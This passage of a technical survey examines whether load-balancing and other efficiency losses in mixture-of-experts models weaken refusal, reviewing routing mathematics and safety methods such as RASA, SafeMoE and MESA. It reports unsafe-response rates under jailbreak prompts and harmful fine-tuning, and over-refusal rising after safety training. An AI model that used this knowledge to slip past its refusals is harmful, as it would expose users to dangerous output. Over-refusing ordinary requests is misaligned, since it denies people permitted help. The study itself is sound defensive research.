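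For load balancing, part of this experiment already exists. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) trained a 0.9-billion-parameter model twice, once with the balancing loss at a weight of 0.01 and once at zero. Average scores on eight ordinary benchmarks were 47.53 with the loss and 47.98 without it. The comparison did not cover refusal, and testing that would require giving both models the same safety training first.

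A second control varies the weight of the efficiency loss while keeping the data fixed. A large weight can make the whole model worse, so the models compared should have similar general ability.

The third control is to produce an equal loss of ability by another method. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) chose how many weights to prune so that the pruned model's perplexity matched that of a 6-bit model. It then compared the models' internal features, but the same matching would work for refusal. Random damage is another useful baseline. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a heavily pruned model gave genuine refusals to 32.5% of harmful inputs after the removal of 30 components that had seemed critical for safety, and to 32.6% after the removal of random components instead.

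Wang and Bagci offer a way to turn random damage into a numerical prediction. In their model, the share of ability $m$ that survives damage of strength $h$ is roughly $c_m = e^{-n_m h}$, where $n_m$ measures how fragile that ability is. If refusal followed the same rule, eliminating $h$ would give

$$c_{\text{refusal}} = \left(c_{\text{general}}\right)^{n_{\text{refusal}}/n_{\text{general}}}$$

If random damage shows that refusal is twice as fragile as general ability, a compressed model that keeps 90% of its general ability should keep about 81% of its refusal. A much lower figure would suggest some cause beyond lost capacity. However, Wang and Bagci did not test refusal, and their rule held for short answers but not reliably for long ones. Their predictions of accuracy after compression had a median error of 11–12 points, so only a large shortfall would be evidence of another cause.

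The last control adds harmful prompts, with suitable refusals, to the training data. The table gives each view's predictions. The predictions in the compatibility column apply only to losses that reward copying an aligned teacher. The first three of these predictions also assume that the teacher's outputs already cover some harmful prompts.

| Control | The loss is to blame | Forgetting | Lost capacity | Compatibility |
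|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data and steps, no efficiency loss | Refusal mostly survives | Refusal falls as far | Refusal falls as far if the model is equally small | Refusal falls further |
| Higher loss weight | More unsafe responses | Little change | Change only if general ability changes | Fewer unsafe responses |
| Equal loss of ability by another route | Less damage to refusal | Less damage if the route needs no training | Equal damage | More damage |
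| Harmful prompts added | Partial repair, weaker at high loss weights | Refusal returns after few examples | Refusal returns at the expense of other abilities | Refusal returns to the teacher's level |

No single row separates all four views. For example, if refusal falls just as far in training without the loss, forgetting and lost capacity both remain possible, and the third control is needed to tell them apart. More than one explanation can also be true at once, since a small student could forget some refusals during harmless training and lose others because it can't recognise obscure dangers.

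Each control needs several training runs, because comparing one run with the loss to one run without it could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Cao and colleagues repeated every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, and compliance with harmful requests differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

### Whether the cause matters to a developer

Those who blame the losses can reply that a developer releases a finished model and bears the damage whatever its cause. Standard recipes also tend to combine an efficiency loss with data that omit safety cases. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* notes that most work on repairing pruned models uses a single generic corpus. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks alone made student models more useful but also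 more likely to comply with harmful requests. If developers almost always combine the loss with data that omit safety cases, showing that it would be harmless with better data does little to protect users.

Developers have good reason to test the whole training recipe before release, but a bad result doesn't show what to change. If the data caused the problem, the developer can keep the efficiency loss and add refusals to the data. If the loss caused it, the developer may have to reduce its weight and give up some of the efficiency gain.

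Adding refusals does not always restore safety either. Qi and colleagues mixed 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share of replies with the worst harm score fell from 31.8% without them to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively, still far above the original model's 5.5%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado got a much stronger effect by training directly on their 500 added examples, which cut Mistral-7B's unsafe-response rate to 1.0%, but over-refusal on the difficult test rose from 13.0% to 66.4%.

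## Load-balancing losses and how they act on routing

Of the four families of efficiency losses, load balancing affects refusal least directly, because it mostly acts before the model has learned to refuse. It could still affect refusal later, since it influences what each expert learns, and a model may come to rely on a few safety-critical experts when it refuses.

### How a router chooses experts

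A mixture-of-experts layer has $N$ experts, and its router keeps a vector of weights $w_i$ for each one. The dot product of $w_i$ with a token's activation $x$ gives expert $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In top-k routing, only the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities process each token. The layer sums their outputs, usually weighted by these probabilities. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them per token.

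The language-modelling loss trains only the experts that run. An expert that attracts slightly more tokens early on therefore improves faster and attracts still more, while the others barely learn, a problem known as expert collapse. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, observed this in a model trained without a balancing loss. In the first layer, every token initially went to the same expert. A second expert later took some of the tokens, but the other experts stayed almost unused. A model trained with a balancing loss, at a weight of 0.01, had lower training and validation losses after only a few billion tokens.

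Collapse doesn't always show up so clearly in average perplexity. Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained models with 2.25 billion parameters on about a billion tokens. Without balancing, 16–24% of the experts in their 64-expert models received less than 1% of an equal share of the tokens, yet perplexity was at most 0.02 higher than with a balancing loss. They ran each unbalanced setting only once, and such short runs may end before the wasted capacity starts to matter.

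### The standard loss and its gradient

The most common load-balancing loss is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $\lambda$ is the loss weight, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that expert $i$ receives, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same tokens. If each token goes to several experts, $f_i$ is the share of all assignments, so the shares still sum to one.

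Take four experts with $f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $P = (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. Leaving out the weight, the loss is

$$4 \times (0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.1) = 4 \times 0.46 = 1.84$$

With perfect balance, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the result is 1. At a weight of 0.01, this imbalance therefore adds 0.0084 to the total loss. (Values slightly below 1 are possible if a popular expert wins most of its tokens by narrow margins.)

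The share $f_i$ comes from counting tokens, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. As *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains, training treats it as a fixed number and sends the gradient through $P_i$ alone. For one token in a batch of $T$, the gradient with respect to the score of expert $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bal}}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\lambda N}{T}\, p_k \Big( f_k - \sum_i p_i f_i \Big)$$

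Suppose the router gives a token probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The sum in the bracket is then 0.46, and the four gradients, without the factor in front, are 0.144, −0.072, −0.036 and −0.036. Since training moves against the gradient, it lowers the busy expert's score and raises the other three. The token's content affects this only through the probabilities the router has already given it.

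Li points out that preventing collapse and keeping the chips equally busy are different goals. A model might predict text best when it uses its experts somewhat unevenly, while the hardware runs fastest when use is even.

Hou and Yurtsever show that this tension leads to gradient conflict. Suppose that uneven use of the experts helps predict the text, and that training has settled, so the router's scores no longer change. The language-modelling and balancing gradients on those scores must then cancel, so they point in opposite directions. A larger weight on the balancing loss reduces the remaining imbalance but can't eliminate it, because without any imbalance nothing would counter the language-modelling gradient. This conflict is between balancing and predicting text, though, and the gradient of a safety loss could point with or against the balancing gradient.

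The balancing gradient also updates parameters outside the router. A token's activation at layer 10 depends on every earlier layer, so the balancing loss for layer 10 changes the parameters of layer 1 too. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) questions whether this is desirable. In principle, these updates let the loss affect any behaviour, including behaviours that have little to do with the choice of expert.

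A load-balancing loss may make it harder for the router to tell experts apart. The language-modelling loss updates only the router's weight vectors for the chosen experts, while the balancing loss moves every expert's vector in the direction of each token's activation. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) reports that the vectors became nearly three times more similar under the balancing loss than under a method that sends no balancing gradient to the router. However, the model with the balancing loss also had a second auxiliary loss that limits the size of the router's scores, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

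### Why balancing scope matters for a rare behaviour

Both $f_i$ and $P_i$ are averages over a set of tokens called the balancing scope. The scope can be a single sequence, a micro-batch (the few sequences that a chip processes at once) or the global batch (all the sequences used for one training step). The choice of scope greatly changes the size of the penalty for a rare behaviour. The calculations that follow are derived from the formula, and nobody has measured a corresponding effect on safety.

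Suppose that a global batch has 10,000 tokens, ten of which belong to a harmful request. The other 9,990 use the four experts equally, while all ten go to the first expert, which the router gives an average probability of 0.9. The first expert's share of the batch rises only from 25% to 25.075%, and the loss, again without its weight, rises from 1 to 1.0000026. If the scope is the request alone, then $f = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ and the loss is

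$$4 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 3.6$$

A sequence-level loss thus penalises the request's concentrated routing directly, and a global loss hardly registers it. More generally, if a sequence makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of a batch that is otherwise balanced, and would score $S$ on its own, the global loss is

$$\frac{L_{\text{global}}}{\lambda} = 1 + \varepsilon^2 (S - 1)$$

Comparing 3.6 with 1.0000026 exaggerates the difference somewhat, because developers average a sequence-level loss over all the sequences in a batch. If the batch has 1,000 sequences of ten tokens, the request adds 0.0026 to this average. That is still 1,000 times what it adds to the global loss, and the push on each of the request's tokens is also 1,000 times stronger.

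A training sequence usually has thousands of tokens, so a short request may share its sequence with text that uses other experts, which would reduce the sequence-level penalty. A global scope is also less protective than the example suggests. If ordinary text already overloads the first expert, as in the earlier example where it received 70% of the tokens, the loss pushes every token away from that expert, including those of the harmful request. The gradient on the first expert's score for a harmful token, without the common factor, is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 under a sequence-level loss.

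Load balancing also makes it hard for a rare behaviour to have its own expert. An expert that processed only harmful requests would receive 0.1% of the tokens in this batch, far below its equal share of 25%. Balancing at any scope would push ordinary tokens towards it, so it would have to process both. This would not necessarily damage refusal, since one expert can learn several things, but training on ordinary text would keep changing the expert's weights.

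The direct penalty can apply to refusals only if the loss is also active while the model learns to refuse. Muennighoff and colleagues turned the loss off after pretraining. Without it, OLMoE's average score on seven tests was 54.0 after supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 after preference training, compared with 52.8 and 57.1 with it. Scores on XSTest, the only safety test of the seven, differed by less than a point. Routing stayed about as balanced on the fine-tuning data as before, although the balancing loss measured on GitHub code rose by 7%. These differences are small and could be noise, but they suggest that a developer can drop the loss after pretraining without causing routing collapse.

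### What balancing does to specialisation

If balancing affects refusal through pretraining, it probably does so by changing how experts specialise. OLMoE's experts specialised by subject and vocabulary even though the model used a load-balancing loss throughout pretraining. Muennighoff and colleagues had worried that forcing the model to use all its experts about equally could prevent this specialisation.

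Part of this puzzle is explained by how many sequences the loss is computed over. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that most open training software computes it for each micro-batch, which often contains only a few sequences, sometimes all from one subject. The loss then pushes even a batch of only code or only poetry to use every expert about equally. They made the chips share their token counts so that the loss could cover many more sequences, which slowed training by less than 3% in suitable configurations.

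| Model size (parameters) | Sequences in scope | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97% | 21.30% |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84% | 25.40% |
| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99% | 48.07% |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78% | 54.28% |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98% | 42.08% |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 57.30% | 46.32% |

The experts also specialised more with global balancing. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on maths, whereas with micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code, maths or literature.

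A larger scope contains more tokens and more varied ones, so either difference could have caused the improvement. Qiu and colleagues separated the two by computing the loss on a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global batch (8.038) and clearly better than with an ordinary micro-batch (8.167), so the improvement came from the variety of tokens rather than their number.

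DeepSeek's engineers found something similar while developing the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. They compared two 16-billion-parameter models on several kinds of text. One used a balancing loss, and the other adjusted its routing over whole batches without a balancing loss. The second model's use of experts varied more by subject. To find out whether the loss itself or its scope was responsible, they also trained models with one billion parameters. Validation loss was 2.258 with a sequence-level balancing loss, and 2.253 with either a batch-level loss or no balancing loss. The small gap therefore seemed to come entirely from the loss's scope.

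Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, examined the trade-off more systematically. They trained 98 small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages that use different scripts, then measured what share of each expert's tokens came from its most common language. When the loss balanced expert use within each sequence, weakening it made the experts more specialised but less evenly used, and the trade-off was nearly linear. Balancing over a wider scope allowed both more specialisation and more even use. The choice among four balancing methods mattered much less than the scope.

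They then trained 9.6-billion-parameter models on two trillion tokens with scopes of 4, 16 and 64 sequences. All the models used their experts about equally evenly, but a wider scope gave a lower validation loss, especially on specialised text such as maths and scientific papers. The small models' validation loss on an ordinary mixture of training text had not shown which ones specialised well, so a developer who watches only that loss could miss a change in specialisation.

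However, the testbed leaves out rare kinds of text, the case that matters most for safety. Each language made up an eighth of the data, and Falke and colleagues chose equal shares so that balancing would not conflict with specialisation. A kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the data can't fill an equal share of the experts, no matter how wide the balancing scope is.

The same limit applies to a theoretical argument that the conflict is avoidable. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that strongly specialised experts can coexist with perfect balance, because balancing restricts how many tokens each expert processes, not what it learns. The proof divides the tokens into equal parts and assigns each part to one expert. This shows that such a solution exists, but training may not find it, and a rare behaviour would still have to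 share an expert with something more common.

Some systems also cap the number of tokens that an expert may process at once and let the excess skip the experts. In the testbed, strict caps prevented specialisation. The damage from skipped tokens outweighed the benefits of specialisation, so the best strategy under these caps was strong balancing over a single sequence. If most of the tokens in a harmful request went to one expert, a cap could cut off some of the processing required for refusal. DeepSeek-V3 drops no tokens and OLMoE has no such cap, so this concern applies only to some models.

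### Balancing with a bias

Developers can also balance experts without any auxiliary loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, gave each expert a bias $b_i$, a number that the model adds to the expert's routing score only when it selects experts. The unbiased score still determines how much the expert contributes to the output. After each batch, an update changes every bias by a fixed step $u$:

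$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar c$ is the average over all experts. With a step of 0.001, the bias of an overloaded expert falls by 0.001 per batch and that of an underloaded expert rises by 0.001. If a token's score is 0.6 for the overloaded expert and 0.2 for the underloaded one, the gap of 0.4 takes about 200 batches to close, provided the first stays overloaded and the second underloaded. The bias therefore reroutes tokens whose scores are close long before tokens whose scores are far apart. If the router scores one expert much higher than the others for harmful requests, a small bias will not change where those requests are routed.

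In Wang and colleagues' tests with one billion parameters, perplexity was 9.56 with a balancing loss and 9.50 with the bias. Balance improved far more, as the busiest expert exceeded its equal share by 72% with the loss and by 4% with the bias.

Much of the bias update's advantage in perplexity may come from scope, because it used whole batches while the loss it was compared with covered single sequences. Qiu and colleagues tested the bias update at both scopes and found perplexities of 8.521 when each update used four sequences and 8.080 when it used 512. A loss with the same wide scope did slightly better, at 8.038.

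The advantage in balance is not universal either. Li and colleagues used the same step of 0.001 in many of their pretraining runs and found that imbalance grew drastically as they added experts. The step may have been too large. If the scores come from a softmax, their average is $1/N$, so with 1,000 experts a single step is as large as the average score. Hou and Yurtsever's results support this explanation. They tested a variant of the bias that takes larger steps when the imbalance is larger, and its best setting fell to about a third of its previous value each time they doubled the number of experts.

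The bias changes which experts run, and therefore which experts the other losses train. Because it receives no gradient, it can't cause a gradient conflict with refusal or any other objective, so a test that only measures gradient conflict would miss this effect.

Hou and Yurtsever's results suggest that the effect can be harmful when the training data is narrow. They trained the finished OLMoE model further on computer code alone. In the table, overload is how far the busiest expert exceeded its equal share on code, where 1 means twice its share. Domain information is how much the choice of expert reveals about the kind of text, on a scale from 0 to 1.95. The last two columns show how much the model forgot.

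| Balancing during training on code | Overload | Domain information | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.141 | 5.46 | 55% |
| None | 5.83 | 0.137 | 7.23 | 50% |
| Loss, weight 0.01 | 4.43 | 0.110 | 7.21 | 49% |
| Bias, fixed steps | 1.01 | 0.074 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Bias, steps scaled to the imbalance | 0.90 | 0.074 | 7.39 | 46% |

Most of the forgetting came from training on code, since it also happened without balancing. The bias added a little more, and its effect grew with further training. After twice as many steps, perplexity on earlier data was 7.33 without balancing and 7.98 with either kind of bias, and the gap was about the same after five times as many. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the bias sent code to experts that had specialised in other subjects, which overwrote what those experts had learned, but they did not test this directly.

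The comparison also disadvantages the bias, which balanced the experts much better than the loss did. When Hou and Yurtsever raised the loss weight to 0.4, overload fell to 0.95, similar to the level with the bias, but perplexity on earlier data rose to 7.60. At similar balance, the loss caused more forgetting than the bias did.

After further training on a varied mixture of text, by contrast, the bias barely reduced domain information, which was 0.145 with either kind of bias, 0.146 without balancing and 0.135 with the loss. A global batch protects specialisation only if its contents are varied. If every sequence contains code, spreading the load evenly means spreading code across all the experts, much as a sequence-level loss would. The same could happen when a developer fine-tunes a safe model on one narrow task with balancing still active, and the experts involved in refusal would be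 as exposed to this as any others. Hou and Yurtsever measured only general ability, so it is unknown whether refusal would suffer more than other abilities.

Hou and Yurtsever reversed part of the damage by setting all the biases to zero after the training on code. Domain information returned to about 0.110, and perplexity on earlier data fell by 2.6%. The experts evidently still worked better with the router's own choices than with the biased ones. But the load also became uneven again, so a developer who did this would lose most of the efficiency gain.

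### What the balancing statistics leave out

A perfectly balanced router may still send a token to the wrong experts. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, argue that ordinary training cannot detect this error. The language-modelling loss depends only on the output of the experts that ran, so the gradient on the scores of the unused experts is zero even if another combination would have predicted the next token better.

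Load balancing doesn't fill this gap. As the formula above shows, its gradient depends on the experts' loads and the router's probabilities, not on the experts' outputs or the prediction error that a different choice would have produced. The bias update depends only on token counts. Both methods can send more tokens to underused experts, which may lead to better routes by chance. But they push a token towards an expert because that expert is underused, whether or not it handles the token well.

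Yoon and colleagues tested how much this matters using correct solutions to hard maths problems written by Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 128 experts per layer. For each token, they kept the model fixed, replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with each of 32 sampled sets of eight, and recorded the probability of the actual next token. On the 79% of tokens that nearly any set predicted confidently, the choice made almost no difference. On the 7% where the alternatives gave the actual next token an average probability of at most one half, the router's choice gave it 40.2% and the best alternative 60.6%. The router's choice was the best of the 33 on only 0.8% of these difficult tokens, less than the 3% expected from picking at random. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

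The 20-point gap overstates what a better router could achieve. Picking the best of 33 routes after seeing the right answer nearly always beats a choice made in advance, even if the routes differ only by luck. Yoon and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, to prefer the routes that had done better. The model then solved slightly more competition maths problems at most numbers of attempts, so at least some of the poor routing was avoidable.

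They did not study harmful requests. The argument would carry over to those that the model is about as likely to refuse as to comply with, because a different set of experts could change whether the reply begins with a refusal. Balancing during pretraining does not teach the model which set would lead to a refusal, so it has to learn this from its safety training, using whatever routes the router already favours.

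## Whether refusal depends on routing in mixture-of-experts models

Load balancing changes which experts process a token, so it could weaken safety without any gradient conflict by sending harmful requests to experts that are less likely to lead to a refusal. This can only happen if refusal depends on which experts run, and several studies have found that in some models it can depend on a small set of them. Researchers disagree about how to identify these experts and how training should treat them.

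### What counts as a safety-critical expert

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, apply the term to the experts that an aligned model normally uses for harmful requests. On this definition, the experts support refusal, and training should keep sending harmful requests to them.

In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) rank experts by how often the router selects them for safety-related prompts. In the two models they studied, safety-related prompts relied on a narrow set of experts, while ordinary prompts used a broad range. They regard this as a weakness because the model's safety then depends on the router selecting those few experts every time.

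Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, look for experts that are active when refusal fails. They pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. The score of expert $e$ is

$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{answered}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{refused})$$

An expert that runs for 30% of the answered prompts and 10% of the refused ones scores 0.2. The 10–15% of experts with the highest scores in each layer count as safety-critical, and training should correct them.

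So an expert can be safety-critical because it helps the model either refuse or comply. Which experts are selected also depends on how their scores are combined. When Liang and colleagues scored OLMoE's experts separately for each training batch, 86–96% of the experts they selected were in the first four of its 16 layers. When they averaged the scores over all batches before selecting, the selected experts were spread almost evenly across the layers. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that some parts of a model contribute more to refusal than others and that routing statistics do not reliably identify the experts that matter.

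### Safety training that changes the route

Ordinary safety fine-tuning updates the router and the experts together. It can lower the loss by training an expert to respond safely or by training the router to send prompts to other experts, since both make refusals more likely. If only the router changes, the model looks safe until an unfamiliar prompt reaches the uncorrected expert.

Liang and colleagues tested for this in OLMoE. They recorded which experts the original model used while reading each jailbreak prompt, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same experts while reading that prompt. But the fine-tuned model chose its own experts while writing the reply. The table gives the range of unsafe-response rates across three kinds of jailbreak prompt. RASA is their own training method.

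| Version of OLMoE | With its own routing | With the original routing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53–90% | – |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 0–1% | 39–46% |
| RASA | 0% | 4–6% |

Restoring the original routing removed much of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. The same test on Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer, produced a drop of about 40 percentage points.

The retrained experts kept some of the safety improvement even with the original routing. On the kind of prompt that the original model handled worst, the unsafe-response rate was 90% before training and 46% when the trained model used the original routing, so about half of the improvement remained. For the other two kinds, about 27% and 41% remained. Training never produced this combination of original routes and retrained experts, and the mismatch could itself have raised the unsafe-response rate.

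RASA did well partly because it changes the routing so little. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted the routing of jailbreak prompts five to nine times as far from the original as RASA did, so restoring the original routing changed the RASA model much less. The test shows that RASA did not rely on new routes, but it doesn't show how well the model would cope with a large routing change like those load balancing might cause.

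### Training experts and router in turn

RASA stops the router from taking over the job by never training it at the same time as the experts. Each round has two phases:

1. The router is frozen. Training updates only the safety-critical experts, using cross-entropy on varied refusals of the jailbreak prompts.
2. The experts are frozen. Training updates the router so that its average probabilities on jailbreak prompts match those on the plain versions of the same requests, which the model already refuses.

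Before each round of training, the method rechecks the model's current answers and keeps only pairs in which the plain request still gets a refusal and the jailbreak version still succeeds. The experiments used three rounds. Finding the critical experts in OLMoE took about 20 minutes on one H100 chip, and each round of training took about four minutes on four H100s.

Training on all three kinds of jailbreak prompt reduced OLMoE's unsafe-response rate to 0–2% and Qwen3-30B-A3B's from 91–96% to 0%. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. Liang and colleagues call this increase modest, but it is modest only compared with ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, after which over-refusal was 50–97%.

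The corrections did not always carry over to kinds of jailbreak prompt that were left out of training. After training only on prompts that use persuasion, Qwen3 still gave unsafe responses to 94–100% of prompts of the other two kinds. When it was trained on only one of those other kinds, it gave unsafe responses to 50–98% of prompts of the kinds it had not seen.

Both phases seem to matter. Without the router phase, over-refusal in one OLMoE experiment was 12 points higher, apparently because more harmless requests were routed to experts that had just learned to refuse. Training the router and experts together also worked less well than alternating between them, which Liang and colleagues attribute to conflicting gradients. These gradients come from two safety losses, one on the replies and one on the routing, so even losses with the same purpose can interfere with each other when they share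 parameters.

To check that they had found the right experts, Liang and colleagues reset the safety-critical experts in the trained model to their original weights. The unsafe-response rate rose from 0% to 69%, but only to 8% when they reset the same number of random experts instead. This comparison is weaker than it looks because RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had no changes to undo. In a more informative test, they copied only the corrected experts into the original model and kept its original router, which lowered the unsafe-response rate from 90% to 26%.

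### How routes drift during fine-tuning

Training can also move harmful requests away from experts that handled them well. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three mixture-of-experts models, including OLMoE, and compared the router's probabilities for harmful requests before and after. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and called the result safety routing drift. If $p_i$ is the aligned model's probability for expert $i$ and $q_i$ is the fine-tuned model's, the drift in one layer is

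$$D(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose an aligned router gives four experts probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for a harmful request. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the drift is 0.18. If fine-tuning makes all four equal, the drift is 0.45.

The routes drifted even when the models trained only on 5,500 harmless examples from Alpaca, and the unsafe-response rate rose with the drift. Both effects were larger when the training data also contained harmful examples. The correlation was strong, but it doesn't establish that drift caused the unsafe responses, because it was measured across successive stages of the same training runs, and anything that grows steadily during training would also correlate with a rising unsafe-response rate.

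SafeMoE, the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, provides better evidence. It adds a penalty equal to the drift at the last token of each request, averaged over layers and over 100 harmful requests. The penalty doesn't use refusals or depend on what the model replies. To save time, SafeMoE alternates ordinary fine-tuning with occasional steps on the penalty alone, usually once per pass through the data, which adds about 2% to the training time.

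Fine-tuning OLMoE on a summarisation task with harmful examples in the data raised its unsafe-response rate from 0% to 62%. SafeMoE's penalty limited the rate to 5%, while the task score fell only from 49.3 to 48.9. On a database-query task, the rate was 64% without the penalty and 17% with it. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the penalty reduced the rate on the summarisation task from 70% to 1%. It also reduced the rate in larger models, from 84% to 7% in gpt-oss-20b and from 79% to 3% in Llama 4 Scout.

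Adding safe examples to the training data, the usual remedy, left OLMoE's rate at 46% on the summarisation task. Keeping the routes stable therefore protected refusal much better than adding safe examples did. This is the strongest evidence that refusal depends on routing, but it is not conclusive. The router's probabilities depend on the activations that reach it, so the penalty can keep the routes stable by preserving how earlier layers represent a harmful request. That could protect refusal whichever experts then ran.

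SafeMoE preserves the original model's routes, and its weaknesses with them. When Liang and colleagues tried SafeMoE on the jailbreak prompts that OLMoE had often answered, the model's unsafe-response rates fell only from 53–90% to 47–82%. Over-refusal in Qwen3 rose from 5% to 23%, about as much as with RASA, for almost none of the benefit. SafeMoE suits a model whose refusals already work and need protection during later training, while RASA addresses a different problem.

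A balancing loss computed on each sequence separately rewards the routing drift that SafeMoE penalises. In the example with four experts, equal probabilities would minimise the balancing loss but give the largest drift of the cases considered. If the balancing loss is computed globally, one request barely affects the balance, so the two losses would rarely conflict so directly.

### Spreading refusal across more experts

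MESA deliberately changes which experts process harmful requests. Sun and colleagues want more experts to contribute to refusal, so that it still works when the router leaves out a few of them. Their method selects experts to train, then trains the router to use them.

The choice of experts depends on how often each one runs on a mixture of safety-related and general prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the busiest experts have little left to learn about safety, and that changing the least used ones does the most damage to general ability. They therefore give each expert a cost

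$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+\alpha)(100-f)^2}$$

where $f$ is its percentile in the ranking, from 0 for the most used to 100 for the least used, and $\alpha$ is an adjustable offset. The cost is lowest at $f = (100-2\alpha)/3$. With the offset of 20 that they used for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the cheapest experts are a fifth of the way down the ranking. The most used expert costs about 1.3 times as much, and one at the 90th percentile about 23 times as much.

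The mathematical argument for avoiding rarely used experts is weaker than it looks. It assumes that as an expert is used less, the curvature of the loss around its weights rises faster than its use falls, and the conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption. The experiments are stronger evidence, because fine-tuning the experts seldom used for general prompts damaged general ability noticeably more than fine-tuning the frequently used ones.

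MESA then applies optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity is routing probability. For each safety-related input, the method looks for target probabilities $\pi$ that favour cheap experts without departing too far from the original router's probabilities $p$:

$$\min_\pi \; \sum_i \pi_i C_i + \varepsilon\, D(\pi \parallel p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi_i \propto p_i\, e^{-C_i/\varepsilon}$$

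The number $\varepsilon$ controls how close the target stays to the original routing. If the original router gives three experts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their costs divided by $\varepsilon$ are 1, 0 and 2, the targets are about 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03. The second expert overtakes the first, while the third, which has the highest cost and the lowest original probability, gains nothing. For general inputs, MESA sets every cost to zero, so the target is the original routing.

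Training combines cross-entropy on the safety data with a penalty for departing from these routing targets. It updates the router and only 15% of the experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 10% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table compares MESA with plain fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The unsafe responses are to prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of difficult harmful prompts, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

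| Training | DeepSeek: unsafe responses | DeepSeek: GSM8K | Qwen3: unsafe responses | Qwen3: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.6% | 55.95% | 24.7% | 96.66% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.3% | 16.15% | 5.0% | 65.58% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 59.06% | 5.6% | 96.36% |
| MESA | 9.1% | 66.11% | 2.4% | 96.44% |

Plain fine-tuning made both models safer but badly damaged their mathematics, while MESA avoided that damage. MESA's advantage is much clearer on DeepSeek than on Qwen3, where GRPO preserved mathematics equally well and did better on a coding test (76.0% against 69.4%). The comparison with plain fine-tuning may also be uneven. In Sun and colleagues' formula for MESA's loss, the cross-entropy term covers only safety data, whereas plain fine-tuning also trained on 15,000 general answers, which could account for some of the lost ability. They also don't report an over-refusal rate,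 so some of the extra safety could come from refusing more requests of every kind.

Their ablations, which remove parts of the method, show that the routing targets are essential for at least one model. With the selected experts and the router trained, Qwen3 scored 49.20% on GSM8K without the targets and 96.44% with them. DeepSeek scored 61.00% without them and 66.11% with them, so most of its benefit came from training fewer experts.

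Sun and colleagues also disabled some experts after training to test whether refusal had spread across experts. Disabling the experts that safety-related prompts used most generally did more harm than disabling random ones. Models trained with MESA stayed safer than the original models in most of these tests.

### The closest tests of load balancing

These methods show that routing harmful requests to different experts can change how often a model refuses. None of them varies the balancing loss, so they don't show whether load balancing changes the routing enough to affect refusal.

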